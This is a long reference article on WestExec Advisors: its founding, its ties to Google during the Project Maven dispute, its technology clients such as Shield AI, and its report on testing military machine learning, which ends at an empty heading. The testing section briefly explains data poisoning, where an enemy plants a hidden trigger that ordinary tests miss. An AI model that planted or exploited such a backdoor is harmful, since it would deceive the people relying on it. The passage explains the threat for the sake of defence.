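# WestExec Advisors and the entry of technology firms into the US defense market

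## The firm, what it sells, and its part in the Project Maven dispute

Former Obama administration officials founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy in Washington, D.C., in 2017. The firm advises companies on geopolitics and national security policy. It also helps technology companies, including makers of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, sell to the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Several of its early members later took senior posts in the Biden administration. The firm now belongs to the advisory company Teneo.

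WestExec's client list is confidential. Public information about its business comes from the firm's own publications, news reports, and the disclosure forms its people filed when they entered government. The evidence about its founding and its dealings with Google comes mostly from interviews the founders gave to reporters and from the firm's announcements.

### How the firm began

A strategic consultancy sells companies advice on governments and policy without registering as a lobbyist. Registered lobbyists must file public reports naming their clients and fees, but only people whose paid contacts with officials meet a legal test have to register. Henry Kissinger set the pattern with Kissinger Associates, whose clients included American Express and Coca-Cola. Madeleine Albright, Condoleezza Rice and the former defense secretary William Cohen later opened similar firms, and clients of each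 were paying in large part for the founder's famous name.

Sergio Aguirre and Nitin Chadda were not well known. Aguirre had been chief of staff to Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Chadda had advised Ash Carter, Obama's last defense secretary. Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016 left both men looking for work. The journalist Jonathan Guyer, who interviewed the founders for the *American Prospect* in 2020, reported that Chadda saw an opening because the senior officials who had most recently left government had not yet started consultancies. The two drafted a plan for a firm that would bring several of them together. Chadda wanted people "who are enthusiastic about serving again", so the plan included a return to government from the start.

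They first approached Michèle Flournoy, who had been under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012. Her one condition was that they find a second prominent partner, so that the firm would not be hers alone. They tried several defense and intelligence figures without success before Antony Blinken agreed to join. Blinken had been deputy secretary of state at the end of the Obama administration and had worked for Joe Biden for most of two decades.

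The founders named the firm after West Executive Avenue, the closed street between the West Wing of the White House and the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. On its website, the firm calls the street "quite literally, the road to the Situation Room". Guyer thought the name also hinted that the founders expected to walk down that street again soon.

Flournoy brought with her some evidence that there was a market. After leaving the Pentagon she had become a senior adviser to Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy which, according to the public records Guyer consulted, had never before signed a contract with the Department of Defense. Its defense contracts came to $1.6 million in 2013 and $32 million in 2016. This twentyfold rise is a good sign that the Pentagon wanted what a commercial consultancy had to sell, but much weaker evidence of Flournoy's own contribution. The totals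 do not separate her work from that of her colleagues, and the Pentagon was courting commercial firms on its own initiative in those years. A company that hires a former under secretary of defense has also presumably already decided to pursue defense work. Prospective clients may nonetheless have given her more credit for the growth than these figures support.

WestExec Advisors was founded in 2017, according to The Intercept (2021), but was not publicly announced until February 15, 2018. The announcement (WestExec Advisors, 2018) listed as principals Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense until July 2017; Avril Haines and David Cohen, both former deputy directors of the CIA; and other recent officials. It offered advice on geopolitical risk, critical tests of clients' big decisions, and help with expanding into emerging markets. It did not list help with selling to the Pentagon,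 which Flournoy was describing by May as one of the firm's two main lines of work.

### Selling to the Pentagon, step by step

In The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon*, she said that WestExec helped American companies abroad deal with outside risks and helped technology firms "figure out how to sell in the public sector space", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement. For this work it recruited people who had recently left government, mostly deputies, with "current knowledge, expertise, contacts, networks".

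A company must first find a military command or office that wants the problem its product addresses solved. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015, a few miles from Google's headquarters, partly to make these matches. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the unit publishes a problem in a notice called the Commercial Solutions Opening, and companies answer with white papers, slides and video demonstrations instead of a formal bid.

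If the unit likes the answer, the company gets a pilot contract to build or adapt a prototype. This is usually an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from the standard contracting regulations and leaves everything open to negotiation, including who owns the data and the intellectual property. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. The agreements are fast, but Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under Obama, told the Bulletin that they are also an ideal vehicle for sweetheart deals, and that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold the contractor to account.

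A successful pilot shows that a system works for one user under trial conditions. Wider use brings tests and security reviews, which can cause a company to fail even if its product is good. *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) recounts that when Google left the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in 2018, one of its two stated reasons was that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that weapons that select their own targets also need two reviews by senior officials, one before design and one before fielding.

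The last step is to become a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the defense budget. Funding becomes steady only at that stage. Many companies run out of cash between a working prototype and that kind of contract, a gap known in the trade as the valley of death. Congress narrowed the gap in the defense authorization act for 2016 by letting a successful prototype agreement lead to production without another competition. Even so, follow-on production awards came to $2.2 billion in fiscal year 2024, about an eighth of the total for all "other transaction" agreements. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the preferred way to buy software and abolished the system for setting detailed requirements, which many in the industry blamed for the delays.

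Even a signed contract may be worth little. In October 2019 Microsoft won the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion, but the Pentagon's chief information officer noted that the guaranteed minimum was $1 million over two years.

An adviser can help most at the start and end of this path. A recently departed deputy knows which command has the problem, which office controls the money, and how to present a product as meeting a need the military has already stated. The adviser can also tell a client what to expect from tests and certifications and when to start, but the system still has to pass. WestExec has hired people with this kind of experience. One of its senior advisers was military deputy to the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, according to WestExec Advisors' *Captain Newt McKissick, USN (Ret.)*. WestExec Advisors (2026) announced in July that it had hired Sean Gainey, a retired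 general who had led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command and, before that, the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones. The firm says that it does not lobby, and one staff member told Guyer that it tells clients whom to see but does not introduce them.

Flournoy described her work as bridging a divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, but Poulson disputes that there was much of a divide. He examined four and a half years of federal contract data and found that only Facebook, Apple and Twitter, among the best-known technology companies, seemed to avoid major military and law enforcement contracts. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Dell all did far more defense business than Palantir or Anduril, the two companies most closely associated with the new defense technology. If he is right, newer and smaller companies most needed a guide to the Pentagon. Google was already large and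 established in 2018, and its difficulty came from its own staff.

### Project Maven and the protest at Google

Work created Project Maven on April 26, 2017, while he was still deputy secretary. His order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the "first task" of applying machine learning to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to detect objects, classify them and alert human analysts. The team had to organize data labeling, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing programs of record in 90-day sprints. The team reported directly to Work every month.

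Work later said there was so much video that three teams of seven people working constantly could get through only about 15 percent of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*, he called Maven a "pathfinder" and said the Pentagon had picked "the absolute least objectionable thing" it could find for AI to do.

Google supplied Project Maven with deep-learning software and engineers, which the technology site Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Google replied that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only" (quoted in Global News). Many employees were not reassured, and they signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull Google out of Maven and promise that it would never build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April, and ITPro Today later put the number above 4,000. About a dozen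 people resigned. At a staff meeting at the start of June, Google said that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019 (Beavers, 2018, *Artificial intelligence debate flares at Google*). Soon afterward it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Academics had joined in by then and argued the case more fully than the employees had. An open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, had 1,179 signatures by June 25. The signatories wrote that Maven would implicate Google in targeted killing, including strikes on people whom analysts had picked out by patterns of behavior seen from the air. They argued that more accurate image recognition would not fix what was wrong with such strikes, because the faults lay in the law and in the military's understanding of the situation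 on the ground. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review.

Work answered the critics at a conference in Washington on June 26, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). He said he was alarmed and that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". In economics, a moral hazard arises when people take risks whose consequences fall on someone else. Work seems to have meant that Google's engineers could refuse the project in comfort while soldiers faced the consequences. He said the employees worried that the software might help take lives, but asked what if it saved 500 American lives. He added that they had not complained about the AI center Google had opened in China, and said the Chinese military would use anything the center produced.

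The argument about saving lives is persuasive, since unwatched footage may contain a warning that somebody needed. But Work offered no basis for the figure of 500, and he conceded that the analysis might end in "taking a shot". Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke later the same day, objected that a count of lives saved leaves out the second- and third-order effects of a technology. Work may have been right about the Chinese military, but that would make Google inconsistent without showing that Maven was a good project. His claim to have chosen the least objectionable task is also hard to reconcile with his own order, which called for extending similar technology to other intelligence missions if the video work succeeded, so employees who objected to where Maven was heading had understood the plan correctly.

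Flournoy's case for cooperation was broader and less heated. In a 2020 interview with the *Chicago Policy Review* (Gary, *The Flournoy Doctrine*), she argued that the United States had to strengthen its military advantage to deter China. She considered AI and unmanned systems an important part of this, though she thought new ways of operating mattered even more. Commercial companies had the software, so the Pentagon had to find a way to get it from them. Josh Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board, who was on the same panel as Roff, shared the protesters' fear of AI but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that because AI was dangerous, the military needed the companies' help to use it safely. Much depends on whether a company that takes part gains any say over how the military uses its product, and in 2018 nobody had much evidence either way.

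### WestExec's ties to Google

The firm's clearest connection with Maven is Work. He launched the project as an official, left the Pentagon in July 2017, and was a WestExec principal when he criticized the protesters. Defense One mentioned that he had recently joined the advisory board of Govini, a data company, but not that he belonged to WestExec. He had also sat on the board of the weapons maker Raytheon since 2017, according to Guyer. Concluding that he spoke for pay would be unfair, since anyone who had started Maven could be expected to defend it. But WestExec sold technology companies help with the kind of business Google was giving up, so his audience had reason to want to know about his role there.

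WestExec also had a partnership with Jigsaw, a think tank inside Google's parent company, Alphabet. WestExec said in its launch release that the two would work on "supporting next generation national security and technology leaders". Flournoy told The Intercept that the aim was to bring the national security and cybersecurity communities together to develop policy. Jigsaw's spokesperson described it only as "information sharing about the role of technology in global security issues". None of the three mentioned a fee. Guyer thought WestExec took on partners partly to look more established. That would explain why the firm included an arrangement with so little visible content in its launch. It later removed Jigsaw from its list of partners.

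"We do not have Google as a client — yet," Flournoy said in the same interview. The "yet" suggests that she saw the partnership as a possible way to win Google as a client. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California San Diego, had once worked at Google and, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, helped to write the researchers' letter. She thought the arrangement suggested that "Google cultivates relationships with people closely tied to defense and law enforcement", and she doubted that Google would stay out of war. Her objection is to these relationships and does not depend on WestExec having done any work on Maven.

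The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, wrote, without offering evidence, that the firm was involved in Google's contract work on Maven. Flournoy told Guyer, "WestExec has done no work on Project Maven. Period." No known contract or client disclosure contradicts her, and the *American Prospect* amended Guyer's article to clarify how WestExec, Work and Google were related. Her denial covers only Maven, so it doesn't rule out Guyer's report that she and Blinken kept talking informally with Google engineers and executives about geopolitical threats after Jigsaw had disappeared from the list.

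There were also ties through individuals. Later in 2018, Google's cloud division hired Andrew Moore as its new head of AI while he and Work were leading a task force on military AI, Business Insider reported. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Flournoy had co-founded and run, hosted the task force.

### Google's return, and what became of Maven

Google's withdrawal was partial from the start. In May 2018, at the height of the protest, its representatives were handing out pitch sheets at a special-operations trade show in Florida. When Google dropped out of the JEDI competition later that year, it cited possible conflicts with its new principles as well as the certifications it lacked. Poulson gives more weight to the certifications. He argues that Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win and that Google was sparing itself an embarrassing loss. In 2020 Google won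 a secure cloud contract through the Defense Innovation Unit. By then its position was to sell the Pentagon cloud computing and cybersecurity while keeping away from weapons.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. In April 2026 it amended an existing $200 million contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Days later the Pentagon announced such agreements with seven companies, including Google, according to The American Conservative's *Pentagon Announces AI Deal with Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Others*.

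Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but management did not give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, attributes this partly to layoffs, which have weakened the position of technology workers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven added that Google had since closed its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize.

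The terms of the deal bear on Marcuse's argument that the military needs to work with careful companies. The agreement includes a statement that Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this statement does not bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If they are right, Google is working with the military but has gained very little say in how it uses Gemini.

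Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on Project Maven without Google, and the Pentagon has made Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, a program of record. Neither Nolan nor the Bulletin says that WestExec played any part in this or in Google's change of course.

Shanahan said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the system now draws on about 170 intelligence sources and that detecting and classifying objects is still its core function. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same audience that American forces had carried out more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in about 38 days of the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The 2018 researchers were therefore right that Maven would become part of targeting on a large scale, but their prediction about human review has so far come true only in part. American commanders say that a person still makes the final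 decision on every strike. Shanahan said that the whole process can take less than ten minutes for targets that appear during the fighting, and he worried that pressure to find more targets could turn approval into a formality.

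## Shield AI, Windward and other technology clients

Flournoy told a University of Chicago interviewer that WestExec was trying to help "smaller, cutting-edge technology firms" find their way around the Pentagon, according to Consulting.us' *WestExec Advisors home to several likely Biden cabinet appointees*. Shield AI, a San Diego company that makes drones and the software that flies them, fits this description. Reporters have learned more about its dealings with WestExec than about those of most other technology clients.

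### What Shield AI makes

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan and Andrew Reiter, a specialist in autonomous systems. Military work was unpopular in Silicon Valley then. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders turned down a first investment of $5 million because it would have required them to give up their military plans.

Cushman reports in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* that Ryan Tseng has called the company's strategy "climbing the aviation food chain". Shield AI started at the bottom, with quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that helped soldiers clear buildings. The drone flies in first, and its onboard computer uses sensor data to map the surroundings and decide where to go next. It can work without GPS or a radio link, both of which may fail indoors or be jammed by an enemy.

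Shield AI calls this software Hivemind and has since moved it into larger aircraft. In 2021 the company bought the V-BAT, a 135-pound drone that takes off and lands vertically, and Heron Systems, whose AI pilot had won a Pentagon-sponsored contest of simulated dogfights. In October 2025 it announced the X-BAT, a jet that also takes off vertically. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force production contract to put Hivemind in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside other aircraft under human supervision. The company's current product list includes Hivemind, the V-BAT and the X-BAT, but no quadcopter.

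### How Shield AI became known as a client

WestExec would tell Guyer only what kinds of client it had, including "large U.S. tech" and "emerging U.S. tech". His July 2020 article also mentioned an unnamed client whose drones could scan the whole interior of a building almost instantly. On November 28, 2020, the New York Times named Shield AI as a client in "Biden Aides' Ties to Consulting and Investment Firms Pose Ethics Test", by Eric Lipton and Kenneth Vogel. The media watchdog FAIR credited the article with examining WestExec's links to Biden's appointees in depth. Guyer's unnamed client is very probably Shield AI, although he cited the Times rather than his own earlier reporting when he wrote about the company in 2021.

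The Times added that Shield AI had signed an Air Force contract that year worth as much as $7.2 million, in a passage that LittleSis, a database of corporate and political connections, reproduces. The sum matches a Small Business Innovation Research award that Shield AI (2020) announced on September 23, 2020. The program pays small companies to develop technology the government may want. Under the contract, Shield AI would work with the Strategic Capabilities Office, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, on software for Army aviation units. It planned to use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train teams of fixed-wing drones to scout and find targets without GPS.

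No public evidence ties WestExec's advice to the award. The Times mentioned the contract in describing the company, and Shield AI's announcement doesn't mention WestExec. Ryan Tseng credited a "highly rigorous award selection process". The timing would allow a connection, because Guyer reported Shield AI as a client two months before the announcement. But Shield AI had other ways to reach buyers. It already had partnerships with deployed military units, and it opened an office near Washington. "You have to put the technology in the face of the leaders", its executive Cochran told Inside Defense in explaining the move (*AI company Shield AI opens new office, names retired colonel to VP role*).

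By late 2021 the company had also won part of a $14 million Pentagon contract to increase American drone production and part of a multibillion-dollar Air Force contract for teams of robots. Guyer asked whether revolving-door connections had helped it find customers and answered, "It can't hurt." That answer is reasonable, but it is far from evidence that the connections did help.

Only one piece of WestExec-related work for Shield AI has been publicly described. Wired reported that Flournoy had advised the company on "an ethical framework" for its technologies, according to Guyer. This advice may also have helped Shield AI sell its products. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a small company that can explain how its product meets them will have an easier time with a cautious buyer. It is unknown whether Flournoy also advised the company on finding buyers.

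### The Washington Post event

On Veterans Day 2021 the columnist David Ignatius hosted an online event for the Washington Post about technology and the military. Flournoy appeared in one session with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Brandon Tseng appeared alone in the next. Raytheon sponsored the event, and an interview with the president of its missiles division ran between the two sessions.

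In The Washington Post's transcript, *Digital Transformation of the Military*, Ignatius introduced Flournoy as managing partner of WestExec and said the firm tried to bring smaller technology companies into Pentagon procurement. He asked whether, in her work there, she saw companies with good ideas about AI that could not get a hearing. She answered with examples of AI that was making progress at the Pentagon, including Shield AI's help for special operations teams that need to know who is inside a compound before they enter. She called such uses benign and "very far away from lethal applications". She did not say that Shield AI had been a client.

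Guyer objected in the *American Prospect* that the audience had been watching a consultant and two of her clients without knowing it. Flournoy had advised Shield AI and Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, and had recently joined the board of another Schmidt organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project. She also praised the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had led with Robert Work, without mentioning that Work was a WestExec consultant. Guyer noted that Ignatius had written a column about Shield AI earlier that year and had again left out the company's connection with WestExec.

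The Post's chief communications officer, Kristine Coratti Kelly, largely conceded the point, replying that Ignatius and the staff "were not aware of most of the connections you cite" and that the paper would review how it researched its guests. Guyer printed no reply from Flournoy or Shield AI.

In Flournoy's defense, Ignatius had asked about her work at WestExec, so an attentive viewer might have guessed that the company she named in reply was a client. But it would have been better to tell viewers that she had advised the company, so they could judge whether she was describing it too gently. Her description fit the quadcopter but not the 2020 contract, which Shield AI had said would increase the "lethality of US Army aviation units". A few minutes after she spoke, Tseng told Ignatius that Hivemind would be able to learn missions such as penetrating an air defense system, and that Heron's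 AI had beaten F-16 pilots in air combat.

### Shield AI's registered lobbyists

Shield AI's dealings with Congress are much better documented. The company registered to lobby on its own behalf effective January 31, 2021, and spent just under $1 million on federal lobbying that year, according to *GOP Senate aide flies off to drone developer* (Hetrick, 2022). The aide, Scott Nulty, handled military matters for Senator Jerry Moran before joining the company's government relations staff.

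Outside firms also registered to lobby for Shield AI. Liz Williams and Company did so in September 2021, and almost all the bills named in its filings, which are collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Shield AI, Inc.*, are annual defense authorization and spending bills. S-3 Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists five lobbyists, including a former adviser to Mitch McConnell and a former deputy staff director of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and gives their subject as "autonomous platforms for border and national security". American Defense International followed in April 2025 and Miller Strategies in April 2026.

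WestExec does not appear in these filings, which is consistent with its statement that it does not lobby. Shield AI's lobbyists lobbied Congress, and a company could easily want help with both Congress and the Pentagon.

Lobbying filings do not always give much detail. Shield AI reported $350,000 of lobbying for the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $1.4 million a year, but Legis1 found no bills or issues listed in the filing. The public still knows the amount and the lobbyists' names, while WestExec has published neither its fee from Shield AI nor the dates of the work.

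### Windward, AnyVision and Schmidt Futures

Guyer confirmed in 2020 that WestExec had worked for Windward, an Israeli company whose AI software tracks ships in real time. Two former Israeli naval intelligence officers founded it in 2010. A former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces sat on its board, and its investors included the former CIA director David Petraeus and a Hong Kong billionaire. According to Guyer, most American military technology companies avoid Chinese money. Windward might therefore have wanted advice on how its investors would look to American buyers, but this is speculation. Guyer did not report what WestExec did for the company, and the work may not have involved selling to the American government.

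According to The Intercept, Jen Psaki, later Biden's press secretary, handled crisis communications for AnyVision, an Israeli maker of facial recognition software, as a senior adviser at WestExec. Jacobin's *Biden Aides’ Ties Should Surprise No One* also reported, from disclosure forms, that White House staff had consulted for an Israeli facial recognition firm. A filing therefore supports the consulting work, but the claim that it went through WestExec rests on The Intercept's account. Crisis communications means protecting a company's reputation when it is in trouble, which is a different service from helping it win a contract, even if the company might sell to police forces or armies.

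Guyer reported that Schmidt Futures also hired WestExec. Schmidt Futures is a philanthropy with no product to sell to the Pentagon, and the purpose of the work is not publicly known. The connection matters mainly because Schmidt, as head of the national commission on AI, was helping to write advice to the government on military AI at the same time.

### Was Palantir a client of WestExec or of Avril Haines?

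People at WestExec often had several employers at once, so a company that employed one of them was not necessarily a WestExec client. Flournoy, for example, was a senior adviser to SparkCognition Government Systems, which supplies AI to government agencies. The same caution applies to Palantir, the data-analysis company that now supplies the Maven Smart System.

The Intercept (2020) reported that Haines had described herself as a former Palantir consultant in her Brookings Institution biography. When senators considering her appointment as director of national intelligence asked which WestExec clients she had served, she named JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Facebook and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. She did not name Palantir, so her consulting for it was evidently separate from WestExec. In her written answers, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted, she said she had worked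 for the firm less than a day a month on average.

Palantir seems to have hired WestExec too. Politico's *Dem-leaning WestExec Advisors lost big-name clients since the election* (2025) listed it among former clients from recent years, along with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, Samsung and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Politico relied on six unnamed people with direct knowledge. Their account of SoftBank has some support, because Blinken and his WestExec colleague Julianne Smith both listed the company as a client when they entered government.

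The two accounts of Palantir are compatible. Haines had to disclose only the clients she had served herself, and Palantir may have hired the firm after she left in July 2020. It is unclear what Palantir wanted from WestExec, since it had been winning government contracts for years and had little need for an introduction to the Pentagon.

### Ridgeline and the startups it backs

Ridgeline, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, was WestExec's partner, not its client. It calls itself "mission-driven", which in practice means it looks for military products, while some other technology investors avoid them. David Cohen and Chris Inglis, who both worked with WestExec, appeared on Ridgeline's website. According to The Intercept, Blinken used the partnership to invest in many of Ridgeline's startups, and the portfolio included drones, AI and robots.

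A consultant on a retainer gets paid whether or not the client wins a contract, but an investor gains if the contract makes the company more valuable. As an investor, Blinken had a direct stake in companies that might sell to the government. The Intercept does not say that WestExec advised these startups or helped any of them win a contract.

### Technology clients with no known defense purpose

Blinken also worked for Uber, LinkedIn, Facebook and Microsoft while at WestExec, according to disclosure forms that describe the work only in broad terms. The forms don't connect Uber or LinkedIn with defense sales, and both companies more likely hired the firm for its advice on foreign governments and markets.

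Microsoft is harder to classify because it is a large Pentagon supplier. Haines told the Senate that her consulting had covered norms for behavior in cyberspace, national security threats, and the Department of Defense's testing of machine learning. She did not specify which of her four clients received advice on which subject. Microsoft may have received advice on any of them, and none necessarily involved selling the Pentagon anything new.

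Weapons makers may hire WestExec for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Colin Thomas-Jensen, who worked on political risk in sub-Saharan Africa, had Boeing as a client. But Guyer reported that WestExec also coached giant defense contractors on how to explain advanced technology to visitors from Congress.

The Intercept reported that Inglis, who became national cyber director in 2021, had earned $15,000 from WestExec and had worked for two cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike and Virtru. Its wording does not make clear whether he worked for them through WestExec. The forms can omit small or confidential clients, as Good Morning America explained, so a company that does not appear on them may still have been a client.

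The grades below apply to the evidence that each company dealt with WestExec. "Strong" means that an appointee named the company as a client in a government filing. Evidence of what WestExec did for each company is weaker in almost every case.

| Company | Source of the link | Known work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Facebook | Haines's answers to the Senate; Blinken's disclosures | Three subjects, not matched to clients | Strong |
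| Uber, LinkedIn | Blinken's disclosures, reported by The Intercept | Unknown; no defense purpose shown | Strong |
| Shield AI | The New York Times; Wired on Flournoy's role, cited by Guyer | Ethical framework; help with sales plausible but unproven | Good |
| AnyVision | The Intercept | Crisis communications | Moderate |
| Windward | Guyer | Unknown | Moderate |
| Schmidt Futures | Guyer | Unknown | Moderate |
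| Palantir, Samsung, GlobalFoundries | Unnamed people who spoke to Politico | Unknown | Moderate |
| Ridgeline | The Intercept | Partnership, with investments by Blinken | Moderate; not a client |
| CrowdStrike, Virtru | The Intercept, on Inglis | Unknown | Weak; possibly Inglis's own clients |

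## The report on testing military machine learning

WestExec's best-documented project was for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which funds work on potential risks from advanced AI and had nothing to sell to the Pentagon. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy contracted WestExec to write and distribute a report on how the Department of Defense tests deep learning systems, which use large neural networks to learn from examples. The contract was for $540,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish pages about contractor agreements, and WestExec staff reviewed this one before publication.

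The contract was large for one policy report, but it also covered distribution. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in October 2020, November 2020 and May 2021. At least two of those updates came after publication, so part of the total may have paid for promotion or follow-up work.

WestExec released *Building Trust Through Testing* on October 5, 2020. Flournoy and Haines wrote it with Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at the firm who had worked on Middle East policy. All three came from policy or law, though Haines also has a physics degree. They interviewed people who knew more about testing, including officials at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office.

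Haines was probably referring to this report when she told the Senate that her consulting had covered the Pentagon's testing of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was one of the clients she named, and the subject matches its contract. Her share of the $540,000 is not public. She had left WestExec in July, and when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a panel on the report, it listed only the other two authors as affiliated with the firm.

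### Why learned systems are hard to test

The Pentagon calls this work TEVV, short for test and evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job in real conditions. The military has traditionally tested in two stages. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, developmental testing checks that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing then tries the system on realistic missions.

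Checking each part against a written specification suits a radar or a missile whose design stays fixed. In a machine learning system, an algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the rules by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers cannot read those numbers as they would read a program, so testers mostly have to judge the system by trying it.

The report raises brittleness as one difficulty. A model can do well on data that resembles its training examples and fail badly on anything else. Software trained on video of trucks in the desert may miss the same trucks in snow. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), notes that it is also hard to tell in advance where a model's competence ends.

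Even a simple reliability guarantee can take thousands of trials to establish. Suppose the Pentagon wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or more than 4,700 in total if there were one failure. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as reliable as required, but it would have only about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

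Running three thousand trials may be easy with recorded images but impossible with live flights. The result also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. If a tenth of real missions take place in conditions the testers left out, and the system fails 5 percent of the time in those conditions, its overall failure rate is at least 5 in 1,000, five times the limit, even if it passed every trial. Testers can look for such gaps by deliberately using unfamiliar data, but they first have to think of the right kind.

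Scarce data makes testing harder. The military has few recordings of rare events or of an enemy's newest equipment. Testers also need examples that the developer did not use for training, but they may not know which ones it used. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from machine learning research don't suit Pentagon purchases, because one organization builds the system and another tests it. Retraining adds more work because the old results may not apply to the new model.

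A model also has to work as part of a larger system. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later drew up a framework with four kinds of test, described in its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). Testers examine the model alone, the model inside its system, the people working with it, and finally whole missions against realistic adversaries. A good model can still fail at any of the later stages. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give the example of the Patriot air defense batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The Patriot was not a learned system and had been tested for decades. But its operators had become used to trusting it, and when its assumptions stopped holding, they had no way to question its sensor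 data.

An enemy who can tamper with training data can teach a model a deliberate mistake, such as ignoring any vehicle with a certain marking. This is called data poisoning, and ordinary tests will probably miss it because the marking never appears in them. "The adversary gets a vote," Flournoy said at the panel, according to CSET. The 3,000 trials in the example above would give little assurance against an enemy who searches for inputs that make the system fail, because they estimate how often it fails by chance.

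### What the authors recommended

The report called for a body within the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate TEVV. A FedScoop article reposted by CSET describes it as a cross-functional team drawn from the military services and civilian offices that would report to the deputy secretary's office. It would mainly research testing but would also assess particular models. Project Maven had started as this kind of team, so the Pentagon knew how to set one up. Maven's former test director, Jane Pinelis, was by then head of testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a member of the report's launch panel. Such a team is vulnerable because its members' home offices can call them back and because it depends on the deputy secretary's continued interest.

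The report also called for a risk-based testing framework, in which the amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure could do. Flournoy told the panel that no single approach would suit every use. The report's opening, which WestExec Advisors posted on its website, lists uses of machine learning that include battlefield decisions, personnel management and predicting when equipment will need repair. Misidentifying a truck may kill the people in it, while a wrong prediction about its engine wastes a mechanic's time. The principle is sensible, but an office in a hurry to field a system has an incentive to assign it a low risk level.

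The report recommended that the Pentagon fund research with industry and universities, and Chefitz told the panel that it should look at the best private practices. She mentioned simulation, standards for safety-critical systems, and the lessons of accidents with self-driving cars. The comparison with cars is limited because carmakers can collect data on ordinary driving every day, while the military cannot collect data on a future war. Enemies will also try to make military software fail, whereas few people try to do this to a car's software.

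Flournoy recommended that both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies invest in red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to break the system. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory warned the panel that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range, and that engineers must first work out which failsafes to build in.

The report's last major proposal was for Congress to give the Pentagon new budget authority to buy testing tools, studies and other help from the private sector, on the grounds that existing rules were not flexible enough. Congress normally appropriates separate funds for research, purchases and operations, and a machine learning system may need testing at all three stages.

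### Does better testing speed up deployment?

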